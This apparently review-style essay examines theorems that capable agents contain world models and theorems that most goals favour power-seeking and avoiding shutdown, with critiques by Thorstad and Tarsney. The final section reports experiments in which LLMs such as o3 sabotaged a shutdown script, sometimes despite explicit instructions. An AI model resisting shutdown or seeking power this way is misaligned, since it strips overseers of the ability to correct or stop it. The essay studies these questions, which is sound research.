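Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error, so an agent that meets the theorem's premises contains a world model in this sense.

The error shrinks as the goals get deeper, even for an agent that usually fails. If p is 0.3 and the agent can handle goals of up to 201 steps, the error is at most 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.145 for one that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If p is 0.001, the perfect agent's error can be as large as 0.003, three times the probability.

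The theorem requires agents that look more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even when its choices don't let us bound any single transition probability. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

### How bets reveal a probability

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a robot that tries to pick up a slippery parcel succeeds with probability 0.3, and can always put the parcel down and try again. Before making ten tries, it must predict either that at most k will succeed or that more than k will. It commits to a prediction by its first action, such as turning left or right, and achieves the goal if that prediction comes true.

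| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

The best bet switches at k = 3. A perfect robot would switch there only if its chance of success on each try were between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 tries the switch comes at 30, which narrows the range to 0.296 to 0.306. The observer only needs to see which way the robot turns.

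Nayebi converts the switch into an estimate by adding up the probabilities that the agent bets on "more than k" for each k from 0 to n, subtracting a half and dividing by n. This also works for agents that choose at random. The perfect robot bets on "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, so the sum is 3 and the estimate is 2.5/10, or 0.25. With 100 tries, the sum is 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Subtracting the half makes the estimate slightly too low here, but the effect disappears as n grows.

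Low regret restricts where the agent can make mistakes. At k = 3, betting on "more than 3" lowers the robot's chance of success from 65% to 35%, a normalised regret of 0.46. At k = 7, betting on "more than 7" lowers it from 99.8% to 0.2%, a regret of almost 1. An agent with low regret can therefore bet wrongly near the switch but only rarely elsewhere. Bets near the switch also become a smaller share of the total as n grows. With ten tries, the less likely side has at least a 25% chance of winning in 2 of the 11 bets, and with 100 tries in only 6 of 101.

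### Average success instead of success everywhere

Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, because it requires some success at every goal. But the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The conclusion approximately held for agents that violated the premise, which suggests that a weaker premise might be enough.

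Nayebi's theorem has such a premise. It requires only that the agent's regret be low on average, over all transitions and all values of k. The average error in the estimated probabilities is then at most

2t × (the average of √(p(1 − p)/n)) + δ̄/c + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n

where δ̄ is the average regret, t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). We can choose any γ between 0 and ½. It sets how far from even a bet must be before the proof relies on the agent's answer. If γ is ¼, then t is about 1.73 and c about 0.67. For a transition with a probability of 0.3, the first term is 0.16 with 100 tries and 0.016 with 10,000. An average regret of 0.05 adds 0.075 in both cases.

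So more tries no longer make up for regret, as they did under the stricter premise. Suppose the robot bets as though its chance of picking up the parcel were 0.35 instead of 0.3. With a very large number of tries, it loses almost every bet in which k is between 30% and 35% of n and bets correctly on the rest. Its average regret is about 0.05, and the observer's estimate is wrong by 0.05 however large n becomes. The 2025 theorem excludes this robot because it fails almost completely at some goals. Nayebi's theorem covers it, and so guarantees a less accurate estimate.

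Nayebi's theorem also allows agents to choose at random, as do the results in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes. Cifuentes still requires the agent to do well at every goal, but its normalised regret must now be below ½. The bound is ½ because an agent that decides each bet by flipping a coin wins half the time, so it always does at least half as well as possible, even though it knows nothing about the parcel. An agent that never randomises can't do this, so the 2025 theorem applies even to agents that perform much worse.

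Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough when the agent doesn't randomise. A bet on "at most 3 successes in ten tries" covers 176 sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes instead has the agent choose between a run of r successes and a run of s failures. The robot should prefer one success (0.3) to four failures in a row (0.7⁴, or 0.24), but prefer three failures in a row (0.34) to one success. Those two choices alone place its chance of success between 0.276 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

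*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) allows the limit on regret to fail for a small share of goals. Its method recovers probabilities only for the actions that a situation *affords*, meaning those likely to have their intended result. For instance, a robot arm can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose the agent's chance of success is within 0.1 of the best possible for 99% of goals up to depth 100. By the paper's formula, the chance that an estimate is wrong by more than about 0.11 is then at most 0.04%. If the limit holds for only 90% of goals, this upper bound rises to 19%.

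This calculation assumes that failing at one goal doesn't make the agent more likely to fail at another. But the robot that thinks its chance is 0.35 fails at a whole series of neighbouring bets for the same reason. The independence assumption, which seems meant to make the maths tractable, therefore excludes the kind of failure that a mistaken world model causes.

### What the agent can't see

The 2025 theorem left open what happens when the agent can't observe the state directly. Cifuentes extends it to this case by keeping the goals in terms of the real states, even if the agent can't see them. Even an agent that sees nothing can then do as well as possible. Because there is no deadline, it can place its bet and then act at random until it has made all its tries. It needs to know only the probability it is betting on. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead,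 an agent that saw nothing could succeed without knowing the underlying probabilities, and that penalising delay might also make the result false.

In Nayebi's version, the agent instead bets on whether some observation will follow a fixed series of actions. A plain bet shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments where the best answer to every possible bet is the same, even though an event has a probability of, say, 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other.

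Nayebi recovers the probability itself by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.3 and the agent is offered ten tickets in turn, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. A perfect agent prefers betting on the event to taking any of the first three tickets, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. With K tickets and an average regret of δ̄, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). With ten tickets and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. A regret of 0.02 raises that limit to 0.21, so the guarantee is useful only for agents that are very good at these bets.

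### How much one ordinary goal requires

Bets about counts of successes are unusual goals. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) ask what we could learn from an agent that is perfect at one ordinary goal, collecting as much reward as possible when some states are worth more than others.

They first assume that all possible environments are equally likely. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Relabeling the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, whichever states carry the reward. For an environment with 20 states and five actions, the size Richens and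 colleagues used, that is about 46 bits. Fully describing its transitions would take 1,900 separate probabilities.

Nayebi groups this paper with others that explicitly recover a world model, but this paper measures only how much information the policy carries. The table shows how each result changes the assumptions. The first row compares the 2025 theorem with the 2024 one, and each of the other rows compares a later result with the 2025 theorem.

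| Result | Keeps | Weakens | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | A limit on regret in every task | The decision may affect the environment, which no longer has to change | Full observation, choices without randomness, and a route from every state to every other |
| Nayebi | A finite environment | Regret may be low only on average, and the agent may randomise and see only part of the state | Enough bets that are far from even, and lottery tickets for exact recovery under partial observation |
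| Cifuentes | A limit on regret at every goal | The agent may randomise and see only part of the state, or the goals may be simpler | A regret below ½, and goals that refer to hidden states |
| Khetarpal and colleagues | Choices without randomness | The limit on regret may fail for some goals, and only afforded actions count | Failures that are independent of one another |
| Harwood and colleagues | Full observation and choices without randomness | One reward function replaces the many goals | Perfect performance, no memory, and equally likely environments |

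Each result in the table has a limitation, and the 2025 result establishes only part of the 2024 result's causal conclusion. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other; the doctor needed to know this only because the ward changed.

The later results also can't recover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a light comes on half the time, whether or not a robot presses a button. The button may do nothing, or a hidden coin toss may decide each time whether pressing it turns the light on or keeps it off. Nayebi uses an example with this structure to show that the transition probabilities can be the same in both cases. If the robot didn't press the button and the light came on, pressing it would have made no difference in the first case but would have kept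 the light off in the second.

### Whether the goals already contain the answer

Harwood and colleagues object that succeeding at the goals in the 2025 theorem is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Betting on how many grabs will succeed in effect means estimating the probability that a grab succeeds, so it is unsurprising that a good bet reveals that probability. Cifuentes agrees that the goals used in the proofs for partly observed environments depend on the world only through the one probability being tested. Nayebi also grants that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

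The objection is strong. Anyone who doubts that a system knows how often a grab succeeds should also doubt that it would win these bets, so in that sense the premise already contains the conclusion.

But the theorems also establish how much competence is needed, which is hard to guess from the premises. An agent that never randomises must know the probabilities even if it succeeds only a tenth as often as it could, provided it does so on every deep goal. An agent that flips coins may succeed half as often as it could and know nothing. An agent can be perfect at one-step goals without revealing any of the probabilities. The premise is also about behaviour, so a doubter can test it without looking inside the agent.

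Testing whether the robot wins its bets on 100 grabs requires watching 100 grabs, and counting the successes would already give us the probability with a typical error of about 0.05. The theorem saves us work only if we test the agent on some transitions and then trust its choices about others. Richens and colleagues hope that people will be able to extract world models from agents that understand a domain better than we do. In such a domain we would have to trust the agent's choices about transitions we hadn't tested, and no theorem here justifies that trust.

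The theorems apply to ordinary work to the extent that ordinary tasks resemble the bets. The maintenance robot faces something like a bet whenever it chooses between repairing a machine and fetching an engineer. If it faces many such choices, and the odds are close for different reasons each time, we may be able to infer most of what it needs to know from how it chooses. If one plan is nearly always better, we can infer little from the robot's success except that the plan is better.

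### Information in the choices and structure inside the agent

An agent could also win the bets by looking up the answers in a table that lists "left" or "right" for every k. An observer could recover the 0.3 from this agent as easily as from one that plans, though no part of the table agent predicts what a grab will do. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a world model, and they are clear that they do not claim the agent uses it to plan.

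A lookup table seems an unlikely design because of its size. For bets on 100 tries in the environment with 20 states and five actions, it would need 202,000 entries, compared with 2,000 transition probabilities. Training under limited memory might well favour something more compact. But this argument, like Wentworth's about scarce memory, is about training and isn't part of the theorem.

One of Nayebi's results bears more directly on the agent's internal workings. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, so on average it wins half the time. The best possible rate is 90%, so its average regret is at least 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. An agent with lower regret must therefore have different memories after the two histories, as Yamin and colleagues'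 agents did at the fork in the corridor. The result doesn't establish what form the memory takes or whether it contains anything like a simulation.

Researchers can test whether a system uses a representation by altering the representation and checking whether the system's behavior changes. Richens and Everitt discuss an experiment of this kind on a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the model's internal activity, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is direct evidence about one small network, which the theorems can't provide.

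### Good predictions without the expected world model

Other experiments show that a network can predict well without the world model people expect it to have. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by these directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

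Vafa and colleagues explain why checking only the next move can be misleading. Imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, regardless of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. We have to look at longer sequences to detect that it doesn't track the board. Vafa and colleagues test whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place, and different ones after routes to different places.

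The taxi networks are consistent with the 2025 theorem. Each turn on a street map leads to one particular street, so every transition probability is 0 or 1, and for both values the theorem's limit on the error is zero. A network that met the premise would therefore have the map exactly right. Since these networks don't, they must fail badly at some goals, and the detours exposed such failures. Almost perfect results on the usual test didn't show that the networks met the premise, which requires achieving a wide range of goals.

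A later experiment is harder to dismiss in this way. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the positions of planets, and it predicted orbits accurately even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have picked this up quickly. Instead, its predictions implied a law of gravity that bore no resemblance to Newton's and that changed depending on which solar systems the researchers looked at. In similar tests, networks trained on Othello relied on which moves were legal next rather than on the full state of the board.

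The orbit network chooses no actions, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. But its predictions of where the planets will go next are close to what Richens and colleagues call a world model. Anyone who knows Newton's laws and the planets' masses could calculate the forces from those predictions. Richens and colleagues suggest that an accurate world model could explain how agents succeed at tasks nobody trained them for. That is possible in principle, but the orbit network evidently contained the information needed for the new task and still failed to generalise to it.

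### Whether current AI agents meet the conditions

None of these papers measures the regret of a leading AI agent on the bets in the theorems. Khetarpal and colleagues do use an LLM in an experiment where a simulated robot arm moves blocks, but they prompt it to act as the world model for a separate planner. When the planner considered only the actions that the LLM judged possible, its average reward rose from 0.79 to 1.56 with five blocks and from −0.84 to 0.21 with seven, over four runs of each. This is evidence that restricting predictions to relevant actions helps a planner, but the experiment doesn't test whether we can recover a world model from a competent agent's choices.

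The condition in the 2025 theorem is almost certainly too strict for real systems, since an agent violates it by always failing at just one goal. Even the small agents that Richens and colleagues trained didn't meet it. Average regret is a more realistic measure, but it requires choosing which transitions to average over, and outside a simulation there is no obvious list.

Real agents may also violate the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, as the warehouse robot did. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't restore it. If we treated the assumption as a Galilean idealization and studied only work that an agent can undo, we would leave out irreversible mistakes, which are the ones people most want to predict.

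Nayebi's lottery bets avoid this problem because they assume nothing about how the environment develops, and Nayebi suggests using them on frontier agents in open-ended settings. For example, before a coding agent edits a program, we could ask it to choose between betting that the program will still pass its tests and taking a lottery ticket with a 70% chance of winning. Repeating the question with different tickets would show how likely the agent thinks success is, and running the tests on many similar edits would show whether its estimate was right.

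But in Nayebi's setup the bet has no effect on the environment. An agent could answer such questions well and then ignore the answers when carrying out a task, much as Zhou and Ackerman's LLMs ranked outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones they preferred. To learn whether the agent uses its estimate, we would also have to vary the risk of an edit and see whether the agent takes more care when the risk is higher, for example by making a backup first.

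## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

The theorems about world models concern what a capable agent must know, while another group concerns what an agent will tend to do, even when we don't know its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that survival, resources and a few other things help with such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels and one whose goal is to paint the warehouse both need a charged battery. Philosophers call this idea *instrumental convergence*, and it builds on Omohundro's list of natural drives.

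Proving a theorem of this kind requires a definition of "a wide range of goals". The best-known theorems define it by counting goals.

### Power and permutations

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent in a finite Markov decision process that always follows the best possible policy for its reward function. (They revised the paper heavily, and its main results date from the 2021 version.) They define the power of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many reward functions R:

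POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and each step the agent waits for a reward multiplies its value by γ. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent didn't choose, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A robot that is switched off for good has only one possible future, so its power is 1/2. A robot that can go to either of two bays and stay there will pick the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With three bays to choose from, its power is 3/4.

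These figures depend on which reward functions we average over. If we considered only reward functions that reward the robot for being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare the permutations of each reward function, which are all the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states. They say that most reward functions favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second, not counting ties.

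The first main result is about keeping options open. Suppose a robot can turn left, towards two bays, or right, towards three. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the two left-hand bays with those of two right-hand bays gives a new reward function that makes right better. Each reward function that favours left is therefore matched with a different one that favours right. In general, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, most permutations of a reward function favour the first action, whatever the discount rate. This assumes the agent has no other way to reach the states involved.

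The second result is about agents so patient that only their long-run average reward matters. Most permutations make such an agent settle in a larger set of end states rather than a smaller one, if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. So for any given state, most permutations make the agent settle somewhere else. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid it. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

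### One shutdown state or six

Suppose the robot can end up shut down or in bay A, B or C, and stays wherever it ends up. We give these four end states rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the robot always goes to the state worth 4. Shutdown is worth 4 in six of the 24 possible orders, so the robot avoids it in the other 18, or three quarters.

That figure assumes that the rewards all differ. If one end state is worth 0 and the other three are worth 1, there are only four permutations. The robot has a reason to avoid shutdown only in the one where shutdown is worth 0. In the other three, no end state is better than shutdown.

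The count also depends on how we describe shutdown. Suppose the robot can switch itself off in any of six parking spots, and we treat each as a separate end state. There are now nine end states, and the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of them, so two thirds of the permutations favour shutdown. The robot and the building are the same as before. (The robot has to be able to choose its spot. If a technician picked one at random, shutdown would again be a single option.)

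The philosopher David Thorstad bases an objection on this weakness in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in forever but never leave. The only activity there is internal and harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the first result most permutations favour entering it.

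Defenders of the theorem can respond in two ways, and Thorstad thinks both create problems for them. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could easily remedy the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can reply that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states doesn't matter, and we can't conclude anything from the fact that shutdown is usually only one state.

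The first response would concede less than Thorstad suggests. Adding Dreamland to the map would not change the behaviour of a robot whose goal is already to be in bay A. It would work as a safety measure only if training picked goals by something like a random permutation. The second response is more plausible. A defender could count only the differences that are likely to matter to a system's goals. If the robot's reward depends on which bay it serves, the six parking spots count as one option and the figure is three quarters again. But that figure then depends on a claim about what trained systems' goals depend on, and the theorem provides no evidence for that claim.

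### Detours, loops and chance

The theorem might seem true by definition, because power means being able to achieve goals. Turner raised a version of this worry about an early form of the theory in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (December 2019), where he conceded that one of the relationships he had reported was "a bit tautological". That earlier theorem linked how much a set of options contributes to an agent's power with how often those options are optimal, but we can't calculate the first without already knowing the second. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had pointed out the problem.

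The same post contains an example in which seeking power is the wrong choice for most goals. Someone can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3 by the earlier calculation, because it keeps all three careers available. But for two-thirds of goals, the best career requires college, and going to trade school first delays it. The 2021 paper uses an environment with this structure to prove that actions that increase power aren't always optimal for most reward functions. So the main results aren't tautologies, since they hold only in environments with the right symmetry.

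Many environments lack the symmetry that the theorem requires. Suppose the robot can't stop in a bay and must either shut down or circulate among all three bays forever, earning their average reward. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it prefers shutdown in half of the permutations instead of a quarter. If one state is worth 0 and the others 1, it prefers shutdown in three permutations out of four, because in those three it would have to keep passing through a bay worth 0. The theorem doesn't apply here, since no relabelling turns a loop through three states into a single state.

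Chance can break the symmetry too. Suppose the robot can choose one of two bays that it always reaches, or one of three that it reaches nine times in ten, being shut down otherwise. The second group has more bays, but relabelling the end states cannot turn the first group's certain outcomes into the second group's uncertain ones. If only one of the six end states has any value, four of the six permutations favour the riskier group. If only one is worthless and the rest are equally valuable, the riskier group is never strictly better, and the safer group is strictly better when shutdown is the worthless state.

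Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet. They also note that their second result concerns where an agent settles, not what it passes through. For example, a robot may stop briefly in the middle of a room and then move on.

### Agents that aren't optimal

No trained system follows the best possible policy, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption of optimality with a property called *retargetability*. The property is defined for any procedure whose choices depend on an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. The procedure is n-retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if every parameter setting that leads to A can be rearranged into n settings that lead to B, with no two A-settings producing the same B-setting. At least n times as many settings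 then lead to B as to A.

In their main illustration, the video-game character Pac-Man can either be killed by a ghost or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0. For each arrangement where death has the 10, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives an arrangement where survival is best. Death is therefore best in two of the six arrangements, and survival in the other four. A program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1 is also retargetable, as is one that picks an outcome at random, but a program that always chooses death is not.

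The conclusion holds even for the random program, which isn't pursuing anything and survives two times in three because there are two fruits and one ghost. The result covers many more procedures than the original theorem partly because "tends to seek power" now means only that most settings lead to the larger set of outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player explores a temple and collects treasure. They suppose that the training reward depends only on which items the player holds at the end. DQN, an early algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no change to the reward can make it leave, and it isn't retargetable in this sense. A better algorithm could stay and take a key or go further and take a sword. If it stays because keys are worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave to take the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate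 that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and so more likely to produce systems that seek power.

This example requires both items to have positive value. If both had negative value, the player would do best to stay empty-handed, and swapping the two values would not change that.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address another gap. Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and a trained agent may not adopt the one they used. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns some goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents were trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

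Now the agent enters a situation unlike any in its training, where it can shut down or carry on. Its training did not constrain how much it values the states it can reach from here, so permuting their rewards still gives a goal that fits the training. If there are n states that the agent can reach and keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, the share is again at least three quarters.

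The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative. The conclusion depends on this assumption because, in this model, the robot receives the shutdown reward only once but receives a bay's reward for as long as it stays there. If γ is 0.9, staying in a bay forever is worth ten times a single reward. With rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the best bay is worth at least 30 and shutdown at most 4, so the robot avoids shutdown in all 24 permutations. With rewards of −4, −3, −2 and −1, shutdown is worth at least −4 and even the best bay at most −10, so the robot chooses shutdown in all 24. Developers often give a system a small penalty per step to make it work faster, and the assumption matters for a system that has learned to avoid such a penalty. In Turner and colleagues' model, the robot receives the shutdown reward forever, like every other reward, and it avoids shutdown in three quarters of permutations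 whether the rewards are positive or negative.

| Result | What makes the choice | What the count covers | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The best possible policy | Permutations of rewards among all states | Matching sets of futures |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Any retargetable procedure | Permutations of the procedure's settings | n distinct ways to redirect each choice |
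| Krakovna and Kramar | An agent that optimises a goal compatible with its training | Permutations of rewards among states it never met in training | Patience, no negative rewards, and no way back to familiar states |

As a robustness analysis, this sequence shows that the result doesn't depend on perfect optimisation, or on the agent's goal being the reward that its developers specified. But all three papers require a decision in advance about what counts as a separate outcome, and they predict behaviour only if we treat the permutations as about equally likely. Doubts about these two steps therefore apply to all three papers. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of a goal among the assumptions they would like others to relax.

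Turner has become more cautious about what these theorems support. He and Tadepalli note in their paper that a capable algorithm doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues reward, since reward acts on the system by changing its parameters during training. He has since said that the earlier paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as the system's goal. He still thinks the later results are informative about systems that choose according to outcomes they care about. In a 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he criticised prominent counting arguments about deceptive AI and worried that some policy proposals rest on unsound reasoning.

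### From shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad thinks the theorems fall well short of what arguments for catastrophic risk need. He separates three claims that people tend to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

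The earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) lists five difficulties with the theorems. One is that the problem they describe is easy to fix, as with Dreamland. Another is that they establish a different premise from the one the argument needs, for example that agents will avoid shutdown, when the argument needs them to disempower people. The theorems also describe agents with no moral understanding or motivation. They treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for a basic model of reinforcement learning to describe. Finally, they assume almost nothing about the people who design the system, though we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make.

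Thorstad applies the same tests to a 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which comes closer to the conjecture about resources. Their agent divides the universe into regions and can move resources between them. Suppose that nothing that happens in one region can lower the agent's utility by more than 10 units, and that stripping the region of resources would let the agent gain more than 10 units elsewhere. The agent's best plan will then take resources from that region. Thorstad accepts the mathematics but points out that the designers decide how much the agent cares about the region where people live, and could make it care a great deal.

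His most important objection is that we can't learn from permutations how a particular agent behaves, or even how it might easily have behaved. Suppose he could help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the permutations give a crime the highest value, yet he is no more likely to commit one. His upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes an AI system's values.

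This objection is convincing for situations that resemble training. Thorstad expects it to hold more widely, because LLMs understand morality well. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is good evidence that the LLM knows the right answer, but weaker evidence about what it would do as an agent, since the rankings Zhou and Ackerman measured were poor predictors of how much effort their LLMs made.

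### How much follows from ignorance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what we could expect of a rational agent if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as random. As Thorstad summarises the findings, such an agent would lean towards choices that preserve its options, preserve its current goals, and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow didn't find a general lean towards power. Overpowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to deal with.

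Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. The paper considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events. The agent's utility function is random. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function, no range of functions is impossible, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers a larger set of lotteries over outcomes.

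"Larger" can be defined in several ways. In the simplest definition, the better position offers every lottery the worse one does and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then more likely to choose the better position. If the better position extends the set of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. In another definition, Tarsney permits relabelling, as Turner and colleagues do.

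The simplest version still holds under the redescription that undermined the count. If a robot that stays on can still switch itself off later, wherever it likes, then staying on offers everything that shutdown does, however many outcomes we divide shutdown into. To apply this to survival, Tarsney has to assume that a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. He calls this a modest idealization, and it seems reasonable for accidents. It is less reasonable when an operator asks a system to shut down, because a system that refuses and later switches itself off has still disobeyed. If its goals give any weight to doing as people ask, refusing permanently rules out the outcome in which it complied.

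Critics can object that this makes power valuable by definition. Gallow made a similar complaint about some definitions of power, because being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up is bound to be useful. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents will make sacrifices or take risks for power, and that they cover several more specific goals, including survival and gathering information. But he accepts that real choices rarely satisfy the simplest definition, since nearly every action closes off some option.

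He also proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. In an example with four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule one outcome out | Expected utility if it can make one outcome likelier |
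|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither position gives more power in a sense that would let us predict what both agents will do. To predict that, we have to know something about where their goals come from. The exception is a position from which an agent could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, since that would suit almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks the theorems are more informative about a system with a real chance of near-absolute power than about one with many powerful rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

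### When counting is a reasonable start

The theorems' assumption of ignorance is less strange for some AI systems than for people. Krakovna and Kramar's argument is strongest where training did nothing to determine which goal a system pursues in a new kind of situation. If we have no idea which goal that is, treating the possibilities as equally likely is a sensible first guess, as long as we revise it when we learn more. Turner and colleagues defend their result similarly, as a statement of what to expect "in the absence of prior information", but they note that developers usually try to specify good rewards.

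Such a guess can matter even if it applies to few systems. Suppose training reliably teaches 80% of systems to accept shutdown and leaves the matter open in the rest. If three quarters of the rest avoid shutdown, that is 15% of all systems. Counting shutdown as six outcomes lowers the figure to about 7%. The count changes the answer by a factor of about two, but a change in how often training leaves the matter open could have a far larger effect. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

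The theorems also made a loose idea precise enough to criticise. Bostrom refers to "a wide range of final goals" but doesn't say how to measure the range. Once Turner and colleagues had chosen to measure it by permutations, Thorstad could construct Dreamland and Tarsney could ask which notions of power work without a count. The college example also corrected the common intuition that an agent should always move towards the position with the most options.

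### What happens when people switch AI systems off

In 2025 Palisade Research tested whether LLMs would allow themselves to be shut down. The LLMs solved a series of simple maths problems, and partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

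Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined why the LLMs had interfered with the shutdown in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The LLMs had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and the prompt didn't specify which took priority. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown did, the LLMs they tested stopped interfering.

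Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen LLMs, reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Clearer and stronger instructions generally reduced interference, but some LLMs still interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. They were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules, than when it was in the user's message. So unclear instructions explain some of the interference, probably including most of o3's, but not all of it.

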